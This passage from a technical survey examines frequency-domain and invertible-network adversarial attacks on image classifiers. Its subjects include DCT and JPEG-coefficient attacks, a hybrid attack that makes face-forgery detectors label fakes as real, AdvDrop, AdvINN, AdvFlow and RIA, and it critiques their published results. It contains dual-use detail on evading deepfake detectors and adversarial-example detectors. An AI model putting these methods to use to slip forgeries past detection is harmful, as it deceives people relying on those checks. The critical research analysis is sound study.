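SSAH changes pixels and uses the wavelet bands only to calculate a penalty. An attacker can instead change the frequency coefficients directly, or alternate between coefficients and pixels. Most such attacks use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does.

### The cosine transform of a block

Take one colour channel of a block, with rows $i$ and columns $j$ numbered from 0 to 7. The transform computes 64 coefficients from its 64 pixel values:

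$$X_{uv}=c_u c_v\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} x_{ij}\cos\!\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\!\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},\qquad c_0=\sqrt{\tfrac18},\quad c_{1},\dots,c_7=\tfrac12 .$$

Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains. The index $u$ counts half-waves from top to bottom, and $v$ counts them from left to right. $X_{00}$ is eight times the block's average, $X_{01}$ measures a gradual change from left to right, and $X_{77}$ measures the finest pattern, which is close to a checkerboard.

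Like the Haar transform, the DCT preserves energy and loses no information. Adding 4 levels to every pixel of a block changes $X_{00}$ by 32 and leaves the other 63 coefficients unchanged. A checkerboard of +4 and −4 has the same energy, but two thirds of that energy goes into $X_{77}$ and the rest into other patterns with odd $u$ and $v$. The DCT therefore gives an attacker 64 bands to control separately, compared with four in a single Haar split.

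In matrix form, the transform is $X=DxD^{\top}$, where $D$ holds the cosine values. $D$ is orthogonal, so $x=D^{\top}XD$ recovers the pixels exactly. The transform is also linear, so the DCT of an altered image is the DCT of the original plus the DCT of the perturbation, as *Feature Distillation* (2018) points out.

### What changes when the step is taken in coefficients

A classifier takes pixels as input, so its gradient $g$ is a gradient on pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient on a coefficient is the sum of the pixel gradients, each multiplied by how much that pixel moves when the coefficient changes:

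$$G_{uv}=\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\frac{\partial x_{ij}}{\partial X_{uv}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad G=DgD^{\top}.$$

The coefficient gradient is thus simply the DCT of the pixel gradient.

Any change to the coefficients is also a change to the pixels, so an attack on pixels can produce any image that an attack on coefficients can. An ordinary gradient step is the same in both. If the attacker adds $\alpha G$ to the coefficients and transforms back, the pixels change by $\alpha D^{\top}GD=\alpha g$, which is the ordinary pixel step.

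Pixel steps and coefficient steps differ when the attack takes the sign of the gradient. In a block of only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, the coefficients are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If the pixel gradient is (3, 1), its sign is (1, 1), and a step of one level brightens both pixels equally. The coefficient gradient is (2.8, 1.4), whose sign is also (1, 1), but a unit step in both coefficients raises $a$ by 1.4 levels and leaves $b$ unchanged. The two steps have the same L2 norm.

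Limiting coefficients also has a different effect from limiting pixels. If no coefficient in an 8-by-8 block may change by more than 1, most combinations of changes keep every pixel close to its original value, but the worst one changes a single pixel by 7 levels. However, limiting coefficients lets the attacker set a separate limit for each frequency, which a pixel limit cannot do because every pixel contributes to every frequency.

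### The hybrid attack on forgery detectors

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, combined steps on frequency coefficients with steps on pixels. They attacked detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or forged. The attack starts from a finished fake, often made with a generative tool, and tries to make the detector label it real. The detector is an ordinary two-class classifier, so any fake it misclassifies is labelled "real".

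Jia and colleagues chose to work with frequencies because forged faces tend to contain more high-frequency energy than real ones, and some detectors look for this difference. Their frequency attack runs as follows:

1. Split the image into blocks and apply the DCT to each.
2. Create an array $P$ with one entry per coefficient, filled with random values between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to $P$, and move every entry by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
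4. Add $M\odot P$ to the coefficients, where $M$ holds a step size for each frequency and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
5. Transform back to pixels and run the detector. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from step 3.

Jia and colleagues call step 4 a fusion module and say that it captures the salient region in the frequency domain. However, the formula changes all the coefficients rather than selecting some, and $M$ only scales the changes according to how the image's energy is spread over the frequencies. Some scaling is necessary because the low-frequency coefficients of a photograph are usually far larger than the rest. Jia and colleagues recalculate $M$ for each image but give no formula for it.

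In each iteration, the hybrid attack takes this frequency step, computes a new gradient at the resulting image, and takes a PGD step on the pixels. It then clips the total perturbation and reverses the order of the two steps for the next iteration. The idea comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Alternating lets each step build on the previous one, unlike the simpler method of computing the two perturbations separately and adding them.

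Jia and colleagues compared the versions on 560 forged frames from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. They made the adversarial examples using a ResNet-50 detector and also tested them on EfficientNet-B4 and Xception detectors. The table shows how often each detector classified a fake as real.

| Version | ResNet-50 (white-box) | EfficientNet-B4 (transfer) | Xception (transfer) |
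|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 60.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Frequency only | 29.3% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Sum of both | 61.2% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Alternating | 65.4% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

Frequency steps alone were less than half as effective as pixel steps in the white-box test. According to Jia and colleagues, the frequency-only attack gets stuck in a local optimum where the loss stops changing. Alternating between the two kinds of step raised the white-box success rate only five percentage points above that of pixel steps alone, but it increased transfer to other models more than tenfold.

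That increase depends heavily on the source network. Hybrid examples made on EfficientNet-B4 fooled Xception 1.4% of the time, and those made on Xception fooled EfficientNet-B4 1.5% of the time. Jia and colleagues ran the comparison in the table only on ResNet-50, the source with by far the best transfer. Attacking a second network at the same time normally improves transfer, but adding EfficientNet-B4 to ResNet-50 made it worse. The joint examples fooled Xception at most 38.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for ResNet-50 alone, and transfer also fell on a second dataset. The ResNet-50 results may therefore be partly due to a peculiarity of that detector.

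The white-box results do not show that frequency steps help most against detectors that look for frequency clues. On two such detectors, the hybrid attack beat PGD by at most 1.6 points, partly because PGD already succeeded on 81% to 100% of the fakes.

The choice of frequency band also made little difference. When Jia and colleagues restricted the frequency step to low, middle or high bands, the white-box rate was 65.2%, 62.7% and 61.2% respectively, and transfer to Xception stayed between 47% and 49%. The pixel step could still change any frequency, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of a band. It suggests that the gain in transfer comes more from alternating the two steps than from any particular frequencies.

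The evidence that the changes are hard to see is weak. Jia and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1, about 25 levels, in the attacks they compared with theirs. They show example images and report three scores for the hybrid attack that are hard to reconcile. The peak signal-to-noise ratio of 42.7 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels, but the mean squared error of 0.0027 corresponds to about 13 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The SSIM is only 0.18. The hybrid attack scores better than PGD on all three measures, but they don't reliably show how visible its changes are.

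*Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) uses frequency steps to attack detectors that output only a real-or-fake decision. The attack starts with a perturbation that was made for a different task but already gets the fake accepted as real. It then uses binary search to move the image as close to the original as it can, and continues with random changes shaped in the DCT domain.

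### A visibility limit for each coefficient

Jia and colleagues scale their steps by the image's energy, which isn't a measure of what people see. *Perception Improvement for Free* replaces that scale with a just-noticeable difference (JND) for each coefficient. The JND is the product of two factors: how sensitive people are to that frequency, and how much the contrast already in the block masks a change. The update is

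$$X_{t+1}=X_t+\beta\,\mathrm{JND}\odot G_t ,$$

where $G_t$ is the coefficient gradient and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. A coefficient with twice the JND moves twice as far for the same gradient.

The paper also tests a simpler version with a JND for each pixel. Both versions use the JND more as a weight than as a limit. In the pixel version, changes can reach 2.2 to 2.35 times the JND, so according to the JND model, some of them should be visible. The paper justifies this with informal observations that occasionally exceeding the JND does not badly harm an image. The coefficient version has no step that enforces the limit.

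These attacks rely on transfer, which needs larger perturbations than a white-box attack. The adversarial examples came from Inception v3, and the test used six other networks, three ordinary and three hardened. The JND versions modify existing attacks. One of these, the Diverse Inputs Method, randomly transforms the image at each step so that the perturbation does not depend too closely on the network used to make it. Ten volunteers compared altered images with the originals for two seconds each and rated their quality from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). These are the results for the Diverse Inputs Method, with success rates averaged over each group of three networks:

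| Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary networks | Hardened networks | All six | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 levels at every pixel | 66.9% | 32.1% | 49.5% | 2.15 |
| JND for each pixel | 66.5% | 34.1% | 50.3% | 3.15 |
| JND for each coefficient | 55.2% | 45.8% | 50.5% | 3.58 |

The strength settings kept the average success rate roughly constant, so differences in the ratings reflect how the limits affected quality. Most of the improvement came from replacing a uniform limit with a just-noticeable difference (JND) for each pixel. Using frequency coefficients added less than half a point here, but 0.9 points when the base attack was a single gradient-sign step.

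The paper describes the improvement as free, which is fair for the pixel version. The coefficient version lost almost 12 points on the ordinary networks and gained almost 14 on the hardened ones, a difference that is not visible in the overall average. The same reversal appears with the other two base attacks. For an attacker who expects an ordinary network, the coefficient version's better quality therefore comes with a weaker attack.

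The paper also compared the attacks at equal image quality, by reducing the uniform limit until the base attacks matched the JND versions on an automatic quality measure. The coefficient version's success rate was then 10 to 13 percentage points higher than that of the base attacks, and the pixel version's was 2 to 4.5 points higher.

The average ratings for the coefficient version were all 3.80 or lower, on a scale where 4 meant slight distortion. The volunteers therefore saw some distortion in a typical image, even though the paper calls these examples almost imperceptible.

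### Budgets in JPEG's own coefficients

Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, gives the attacker control over colour as well as frequency. His attack works on the coefficients of JPEG's brightness and colour channels. In the brightness channel, each coefficient $Y$ may change by at most

$$\varepsilon_Y\cdot\lambda_Y\cdot\max(|Y|,1),$$

where $\varepsilon_Y$ is the budget for the whole channel and $\lambda_Y$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the 64 frequencies. The colour channels have their own budgets and weights. With a budget of 0.25 and a weight of 1, a coefficient of 40 can change by 10, while a coefficient of zero can change by only 0.25.

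Sielmann set the weights by hand or learned them, without a model of human vision. But because the budget is proportional to the coefficient, it still produces some visual masking. A block of grass has large fine-detail coefficients, so it can hide larger changes than a block of clear sky, where those coefficients are near zero. His earlier work used the same absolute limit for every coefficient. Low-frequency coefficients are much larger than the rest, so this made it hard to control how the perturbation was distributed across frequencies.

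Sielmann compares attacks by plotting success against perceived distance, measured with LPIPS or CIEDE2000, rather than by fixing $\varepsilon$. This can change the ranking. Among ordinary pixel attacks, one that accumulates momentum across steps transferred best at a given $\varepsilon$, but it also changed the images more visibly. At a given perceived distance, the plain iterated gradient-sign attack did slightly better.

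He found that, by this standard, perturbations were often most efficient in the middle frequencies. They also beat attacks on RGB pixels when the aim was to make the model err with high confidence. He attributes the advantage partly to control over frequencies and partly to separating brightness from colour.

Most of the effect on the classifier came from brightness. In a CIFAR-10 test with examples made on one network and tried on another, changing a single colour channel barely reduced accuracy. Changing brightness alone worked best at equal CIEDE2000 distance, but changing all three channels worked slightly better at equal LPIPS. Sielmann trusts LPIPS more because it matched human judgements better than CIEDE2000 on all three datasets he checked, including one of adversarial examples.

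The chroma-shift attack, which fooled classifiers by changing colour and leaving brightness alone, could use the network's gradients to find colour changes that affected that particular network. Sielmann's test required the changes to work on a different network, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

### AdvDrop

JPEG saves space by storing coefficients less precisely. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a *quantisation table*, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by the same entry when someone opens the file:

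$$X'_{uv}=q_{uv}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{X_{uv}}{q_{uv}}\right).$$

Coefficients of 52, 23, −18 and 4 become 50, 20, −20 and 0 with $q=10$, and 40, 40, 0 and 0 with $q=40$. A larger $q$ leaves fewer possible values, so more detail is lost.

People can recognise an object in a cartoon that keeps little more than its outline, so Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked whether a classifier would fail if an image lost details that people would not miss. Their attack, *AdvDrop*, searches for a quantisation table that changes the classifier's label. Quantisation involves rounding, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search needs a smooth approximation of rounding.

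The result still differs from the original by a perturbation in the usual sense, and rounding can even make a coefficient larger, as it did with −18. But the attacker cannot choose the perturbation freely, because each coefficient must move to the nearest multiple of its table entry and so cannot change by more than half that entry. The altered image also takes up less storage, whereas adding noise makes the file noticeably larger.

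Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), who present a competing method in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, say that AdvDrop performs poorly in targeted attacks and can hardly increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, because it only removes information. This makes sense, since removing a cat's features from an image does not add those of a particular breed of dog. In their comparison, however, AdvDrop still fooled the classifier on every ImageNet photograph and on 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

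The other weakness is visible block artefacts. AdvDrop rounds each block separately, so a smooth gradient that crosses several blocks can turn into a series of steps with straight edges between them. The scores that Chen and colleagues report suggest that this matters far more in small images:

| AdvDrop on | SSIM | LPIPS | Largest change (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.977 | 0.064 | 0.07 |
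| CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.448 | 0.46 |

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 16, each a quarter of the picture's width. The comparison may still be unfair to AdvDrop. Chen and colleagues say they gave every attack a budget of 8 levels, but a change of 0.46 is 117 levels. They may have applied the budget to the quantisation table, which does not limit pixel changes directly, and a smaller budget might have done less damage to the CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, AdvDrop's LPIPS was well below PGD's 0.216 but almost twice SSAH's 0.035.

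Seams can appear between blocks in any attack that treats them independently. If an attack raises $X_{00}$ by 16 in one block and leaves the next unchanged, all 64 pixels of the first become 2 levels brighter, and a straight edge appears along the border. Jia and colleagues say that their method avoids seams because the DCT and its inverse lose no information, but this holds only while the coefficients stay the same. Sielmann found visible blocks in his own adversarial examples and tried several ways of removing them. A transform of the whole image, such as the Fourier transform, has no internal borders, but each coefficient affects the entire picture, so the attacker cannot give sky and grass separate budgets.

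## Building the adversarial image with an invertible network

An attacker can have a neural network produce the altered image, and adjust the network's weights or internal values instead of adjusting pixels or frequency coefficients directly. Several attacks do this with an invertible network, whose full output determines its input exactly. Chen and colleagues credit invertibility for the image quality of their attack, AdvINN. Its quality scores are good, but invertibility explains less of them than Chen and colleagues claim.

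### The affine coupling block

Most neural network layers have no inverse, because different inputs can give the same output. An *affine coupling block* avoids this by splitting its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and changing one part at a time:

$$a' = a\odot e^{s_1(b)} + t_1(b),\qquad b' = b\odot e^{s_2(a')} + t_2(a').$$

Here $s_1$, $t_1$, $s_2$ and $t_2$ are ordinary neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. "Affine" means combining a multiplication with an addition.

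Suppose $a=10$ and $b=4$, and that given 4, $s_1$ produces a factor of 1.5 and $t_1$ a shift of −3. Then $a' = 10\times1.5-3 = 12$. Suppose also that given 12, $s_2$ produces a factor of 2 and $t_2$ a shift of 5. Then $b' = 4\times2+5 = 13$, and the output is the pair (12, 13).

The way back starts from $a'$. Given 12, $s_2$ and $t_2$ again produce 2 and 5, so $b=(13-5)/2=4$. Given that 4, $s_1$ and $t_1$ again produce 1.5 and −3, so $a=(12+3)/1.5=10$. In general,

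$$b = \big(b'-t_2(a')\big)\odot e^{-s_2(a')},\qquad a = \big(a'-t_1(b)\big)\odot e^{-s_1(b)}.$$

Both the forward pass and the inverse run the inner networks forwards, so these networks don't need inverses and can be as complicated as the designer likes. The exponential keeps every factor above zero, so the division is never by zero.

Recovering the inputs requires both outputs. Suppose that for $b=2$ the first two networks produce a factor of 1.25 and a shift of 2. Then the inputs 8 and 2 give $8\times1.25+2=12$ and $2\times2+5=9$. The first output, 12, could therefore come from $a=10$ or $a=8$, but the second output is 13 in the first case and 9 in the second.

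### HiNet

AdvINN's layout closely follows that of a network for image hiding, which means concealing one picture inside another so that only an informed recipient can extract it. Earlier methods trained one network to conceal the secret picture and another to reveal it. *HiNet* (Jing, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses a single invertible network that conceals the picture when run forwards and reveals it when run backwards.

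HiNet takes a cover image and a secret image of the same size and splits each into its Haar wavelet bands. The two sets of bands pass through 16 coupling blocks as $a$ and $b$. In HiNet's version of the block, the secret shifts the cover's coefficients but doesn't scale them. After an inverse wavelet transform, one output is the *stego image*, which should look like the cover. The other is an array that Jing and colleagues call the lost information, and the recipient never gets it.

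The recipient has the stego image but not the network's other output. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the secret from the stego image alone is an ill-posed problem, because a vast number of secret images could fit. They replace the missing output with random numbers from a normal distribution and train the network until any such draw yields a good copy of the secret.

Training uses a loss that penalises differences between the secret image and its recovered copy. Two further losses keep the stego image close to the cover, one over the whole image and one over the coarse wavelet band only. Each has ten times the weight of the recovery loss. The coarse-band loss is based on earlier evidence that information hidden in fine detail is harder to detect. Invertibility lets the network hide and reveal the secret image with the same set of weights, but the losses are what make that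 image hard to see.

### How AdvINN works

Chen and colleagues put a *target image* in the place of the secret, as a source of features that the classifier associates with the wrong class. Nobody has to recover anything, so they drop the recovery loss and add a loss from the classifier. The attack runs as follows:

1. Split the clean photograph and the target image into their Haar wavelet bands.
2. Pass both sets of bands through two coupling blocks, with the clean photograph as $a$ and the target image as $b$.
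3. Undo the wavelet transform. The first output becomes the adversarial image and the second a *residual image*.
4. Round the adversarial image to the 256 levels of an image file. The budget allows no value to differ from the original by more than 8 levels.
5. Run the classifier on the adversarial image and compute the losses.
6. Update the weights of the networks inside the coupling blocks by gradient descent, and return to step 2.

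HiNet trains its weights on a large collection of pictures and then applies them to new ones. AdvINN instead optimises its weights for the attack itself, using an objective that Chen and colleagues write for a single photograph. The network thus changes the variables being optimised, much as the $\tanh$ substitution does in the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet the optimisation averaged 321 iterations.

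With the published weights filled in, the total loss is

$$\mathcal L = 3\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} + \sum_{i} w_i\,\|\mathcal T(x)_i-\mathcal T(x')_i\|_2^2 + 0.001\,\|V(x)-V(x')\|_2^2 .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. $\mathcal T(x)_i$ is one wavelet band of the image, and its weight $w_i$ is 2 for the coarse band and 1 for each fine band. $V(x)$ denotes the image's features in VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier.

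The middle term is close to the squared L2 norm of the perturbation in pixel space. The Haar transform preserves energy, so the two would be equal if every $w_i$ were 1. The extra weight doubles the penalty on coarse changes. Adding 4 levels to all four pixels of a block gives a penalty of $2\times8^2=128$, while a checkerboard of +4 and −4 gives 64. SSAH penalises only coarse changes, so its penalty for the checkerboard is zero. AdvINN therefore favours fine detail less strongly than SSAH does, and it also directly penalises the overall size of the change.

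Chen and colleagues tried three sources for the target image:

- **A photograph.** They take the picture from the target class that the classifier recognises with the highest confidence. Much of such a picture, including its background, has nothing to do with the class.
- **A universal perturbation.** This is a single pattern, prepared in advance, that pushes many different images towards the target class. It has less irrelevant content than a photograph, and it sped up the optimisation by about 20%.
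- **A learned image.** It starts as uniform mid-grey, and the attack updates it with the classifier's gradient. The optimisation then needed only about a tenth of the iterations that it took with the universal perturbation.

### Scores on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They chose the class that the classifier considered least likely as the target, except for SSAH, which does not use class labels. The main scores are:

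| Attack | L2 as reported | Largest change (0 to 1) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.33 | 0.07 | 0.977 | 0.0617 | 11.515 | 91.7% |
| PerC-AL | 1.93 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.0339 | 5.118 | 100% |
| SSAH | 6.97 | 0.03 | 0.991 | 0.0352 | 5.221 | 99.8% |
| AdvINN, photograph | 5.73 | 0.03 | 0.991 | 0.0206 | 3.661 | 100% |
| AdvINN, universal perturbation | 5.84 | 0.03 | 0.990 | 0.0212 | 2.900 | 100% |
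| AdvINN, learned image | 2.66 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.0118 | 1.594 | 100% |

The L2 column almost certainly contains squared values. The same results list 70 for AdvDrop on CIFAR-10, where the unsquared L2 distance between two images cannot exceed 55.4.

With a learned target, AdvINN has LPIPS and FID scores about a third of those of PerC-AL and SSAH. PerC-AL has a lower L2 but makes much larger individual changes. AdvINN also fooled two other classifiers, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3, on every photograph. Its scores on DenseNet-121 were almost the same as on ResNet-50. Inception v3 was harder to fool, so Chen and colleagues raised the weight of the adversarial loss from 3 to 10, and LPIPS rose to 0.0155 and FID to 2.600.

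AdvINN's loss includes a comparison of VGG-16 features similar to the one in LPIPS, so LPIPS is not an independent measure here. FID has no direct counterpart in the loss.

The older attacks may not have performed as well as they could, either. Carlini-Wagner missed its target on 8% of the photographs and PGD on 10%, even though both had full access to the classifier. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, every targeted attack reached its target on every image at the largest budget. Part of the difference may be that the least likely class is a hard target. The comparison also leaves out DDN and ALMA, which find smaller perturbations than the attacks in the table. Mistakes that Rony and colleagues found in PerC-AL's published code may also have worsened its results.

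AdvINN's lead is less consistent on small images. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used one coupling block and two levels of wavelet transform, and cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 3 to 0.2. AdvINN with a learned target had a lower LPIPS than PerC-AL (0.0030 against 0.0134) but a higher FID (2.480 against 1.518). The choice of target image hardly mattered there. On CIFAR-100, the photograph did slightly better than the learned image on both LPIPS and FID.

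The pixel budget barely affected AdvINN's image quality. When Chen and colleagues raised it from 8 levels to 16, the largest pixel change averaged 8.5 levels, and FID stayed at about 1.6. A penalty on the overall size of the change would have this effect, because using up the budget does not lower the loss.

### Whether invertibility explains the quality

According to Chen and colleagues, the two outputs contain the same amount of information as the two inputs, so whatever leaves the clean photograph must turn up in the residual image. They write this as

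$$x' = x - \sigma + \delta,\qquad x_r = x_t + \sigma - \delta,$$

where $x_t$ is the target image, $x_r$ the residual image, $\sigma$ the information dropped from the photograph and $\delta$ the information added from the target.

Adding the two equations gives $x'+x_r = x+x_t$, but a coupling block does not preserve this sum. In the example above, the inputs 10 and 4 add up to 14, while the outputs 12 and 13 add up to 25. Invertibility guarantees that we can compute both inputs from both outputs, but not that one image gains exactly what the other loses.

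The equations also leave out the network's weights, which can add patterns typical of the target class because they were optimised with the classifier's gradient over hundreds of iterations. The weights could do this even with a constant target image, which Chen and colleagues say would add nothing to the photograph because it has no content, making $\delta$ zero. This weakens their pictures of the "dropped information". They made these by swapping the target for a constant image and keeping the optimised weights, so the pictures would also include whatever the weights add.

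The network has a mathematical inverse, but the recipient of the adversarial image cannot use it because they have only one of the two outputs, and that output has been rounded. AdvINN itself never runs its network backwards.

Invertibility also does not keep a change small. A function that swaps its two inputs is invertible, but it would output the target image in place of the photograph. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020) met this problem in practice in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, where they built a CIFAR-10 classifier that was invertible from end to end. Alongside the class scores, it kept all the information that a normal classifier discards. One of their attacks searched the values just before the last layer for the smallest change that would alter the label, then ran the network backwards to get an image.

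That change had an L2 norm of 0.035 inside the network but 3.2 in pixels, where the largest change to any single value was 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale. PGD's perturbations showed the reverse pattern, with a norm of 1.5 in pixels and 24 inside the network. The network greatly stretched some directions and compressed others. Bai and colleagues report that some of their adversarial images looked very different from normal pictures.

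The losses in AdvINN keep the change small, but Chen and colleagues showed in an ablation that the network matters too. In one version they replaced the invertible module with an ordinary convolutional network. In another they removed it and combined the photograph directly with the learned target image.

| Version | L2 as reported | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
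| With the invertible module | 2.66 | 0.996 | 0.0118 | 1.594 | 321 |
| Without it | 39.61 | 0.973 | 0.0325 | 6.141 | 272 |
| With an ordinary network | 46.04 | 0.901 | 0.0360 | 4.345 | 1,800 |

The module's LPIPS and FID were well under half those of either alternative. It also needed far fewer iterations than the ordinary network, but the version with no network was even quicker.

Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that preserving information is essential, but the two networks differ in more than invertibility. A coupling block scales and shifts the photograph's coefficients, so the photograph has a direct path to the output and the inner networks only need to correct it. An ordinary network without such a path has to rebuild the whole picture. The invertible module also works on wavelet bands.

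To isolate the effect of invertibility, an experiment would have to keep the direct path and the wavelets and remove only the invertibility. For example, the networks that change $a$ could receive $a$ as well as $b$, which would generally leave the block without an inverse. The ablation includes neither this experiment nor another useful comparison, which would optimise the pixels directly under the same losses, without the network.

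Even the version with an ordinary network had a lower FID than PerC-AL or SSAH and an LPIPS close to theirs. The losses and the learned target were therefore enough to match the older attacks on those two measures, and the module accounts for the rest of the lead. On SSIM and L2, however, the ordinary network did much worse than both attacks.

### AdvFlow

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, used invertibility for something that an ordinary network cannot easily provide. Their attack relies on a *normalising flow*, an invertible network $f$ that turns random numbers $z$ from a standard normal distribution into images $x=f(z)$. Because $f$ has an inverse, the flow assigns every image an exact probability density:

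$$p(x)=p(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $z$. If $f$ tripled a single number, it would spread the same probability over three times the length, and the density would fall to a third. Training adjusts the flow to make the density of clean photographs as high as possible. Training doesn't involve the classifier, so the attacker can use one trained flow against any classifier for the same kind of image.

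The attack is a black-box search that uses only the classifier's probabilities:

1. Run the flow backwards on the photograph to find the point $z$ that reproduces it exactly. Use this point as the starting centre $\mu$.
2. Draw 20 random points around $\mu$ from a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$.
3. Run the flow forwards on each point and clip the resulting image to within 8 levels of the original.
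4. Submit the 20 images and compute a loss for each. The loss is positive while the correct class leads and zero once it doesn't.
5. Rescale the losses to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and update the centre:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} L_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

6. Return to step 2, and give up after 10,000 submissions.

The centre moves away from points with an above-average loss, which have a positive $L_k$, and towards points with a below-average loss. The search therefore moves towards images that fool the classifier without computing the classifier's gradient.

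A small change $\delta_z$ to the internal values changes the pixels by approximately $\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,\delta_z$. The matrix $\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$ mixes the entries of $\delta_z$, so independent random numbers become pixel changes that depend on each other and can follow the structure of the photograph. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AdvFlow with NAttack, an earlier method that runs the same kind of search without a flow and treats every pixel independently.

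Their main test used detectors, which are programs designed to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. They also ran AdvFlow with random weights in the flow, which keeps the flow invertible but removes everything it had learned about photographs. The scores below are for CIFAR-10. A score of 50% means the detector does no better than chance, and 100% means it separates the two groups perfectly.

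| Detector | NAttack | AdvFlow, random weights | AdvFlow, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 78.7% | 84.4% | 57.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| Res-Flow | 97.9% | 99.4% | 67.0% |

This comparison isolates invertibility better than the AdvINN ablation does. The random flow was easier to detect than the attack with no flow, so the benefit comes from training on clean photographs. The trained flow helped less on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Two detectors scored 65% against it and 70 to 73% against NAttack, while LID did slightly better against the flow than against NAttack. These detectors are software, so their scores don't directly measure what people notice.

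Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvFlow needed 949 submissions on average, compared with 238 for NAttack, and succeeded on 99.4% of the images instead of 100%. It did better against three classifiers hardened by adversarial training. It fooled them on 40 to 41% of the images, compared with 37 to 39% for NAttack, and needed about half as many submissions. Dolatabadi and colleagues think this is because the flow leads the search to disturb higher-level features, which hardened classifiers depend on more.

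### RIA

AdvFlow changes the random numbers that a generator starts from. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RIA*, change a feature map instead. They use i-RevNet, an invertible network that converts an image into a map of features without discarding anything. Its blocks resemble the coupling block above, except that they only add:

$$a' = a + F(b),\qquad b' = b + G(a').$$

The attack adds faint random noise to the photograph's feature map, runs i-RevNet backwards to obtain an image, and computes the classifier's loss on it. Gradient descent then adjusts the noise while i-RevNet's weights stay fixed. The attack limits the pixel change to 8 levels and stops when the label changes or after 100 iterations.

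On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, RIA changed the label in at least 99.9% of cases on three classifiers and in 96.9% on Inception v3. On ResNet-50, its images had an SSIM of 0.972, compared with 0.897 for PGD (higher is better). They scored 0.042 on DISTS, the texture-aware measure used for chroma-shift, compared with 0.107 for PGD (lower is better). Li and colleagues attribute this to the feature map, which they argue concentrates the important information, so a tiny disturbance there is enough to change the label and the noise gathers in the critical regions of the picture.

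Li and colleagues' evidence doesn't separate that explanation from simpler ones. RIA begins with very faint noise and stops at the first success, while PGD and the other attacks in the comparison are designed to do as much damage as possible within 8 levels. Li and colleagues did not test an attack that minimises the perturbation. One such attack, DDN, searches the pixels directly for the smallest L2 norm and needed a typical change of well under one level on ImageNet. RIA's peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.9 decibels on ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of about 4 levels. Bai and colleagues also found that a small change inside an invertible network can produce a large change in the image.

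### Reversible adversarial examples

A *reversible adversarial example* is meant to protect a photograph from unauthorised models while letting authorised users recover the original, whereas the images that AdvINN, AdvFlow and RIA produce don't need to be reversed. *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018) introduced a way to make reversible examples using *reversible data hiding*, which embeds bits in an image so that a recipient can extract them and restore the image exactly. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, apply the idea to models that take both images and text.

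*Emerging Applications of Reversible Data Hiding* (2018) describes the original method, which has two stages. The owner first makes an ordinary adversarial example, then embeds the perturbation in it as hidden data. An authorised user extracts the data, which restores the adversarial example, and then subtracts the perturbation to recover the original image without loss.

The difficulty is the amount of data to hide. A perturbation of up to 8 levels in either direction has 17 possible values in each channel of each pixel. If all 17 were equally common, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need to hold about 77 kilobytes of hidden data. Compression can reduce this, but a stronger perturbation generally means more data, and embedding the data changes the image again.

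Later papers describe the drawbacks of embedding data in an adversarial image. *DP-TRAE* (2025) notes that data hiding places strict limits on the perturbation, which conflict with making the attack effective. *RAEncoder* (2025) warns that embedding any information can weaken the attack and degrade the image. The embedding can also overwrite part of the perturbation, a problem that *Efficient and transferable reversible adversarial attacks* tries to fix. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Black-box reversible adversarial examples with invertible neural network*, also criticise the loss of quality, and add that most earlier schemes assume access to the target model's parameters.

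### RevINN

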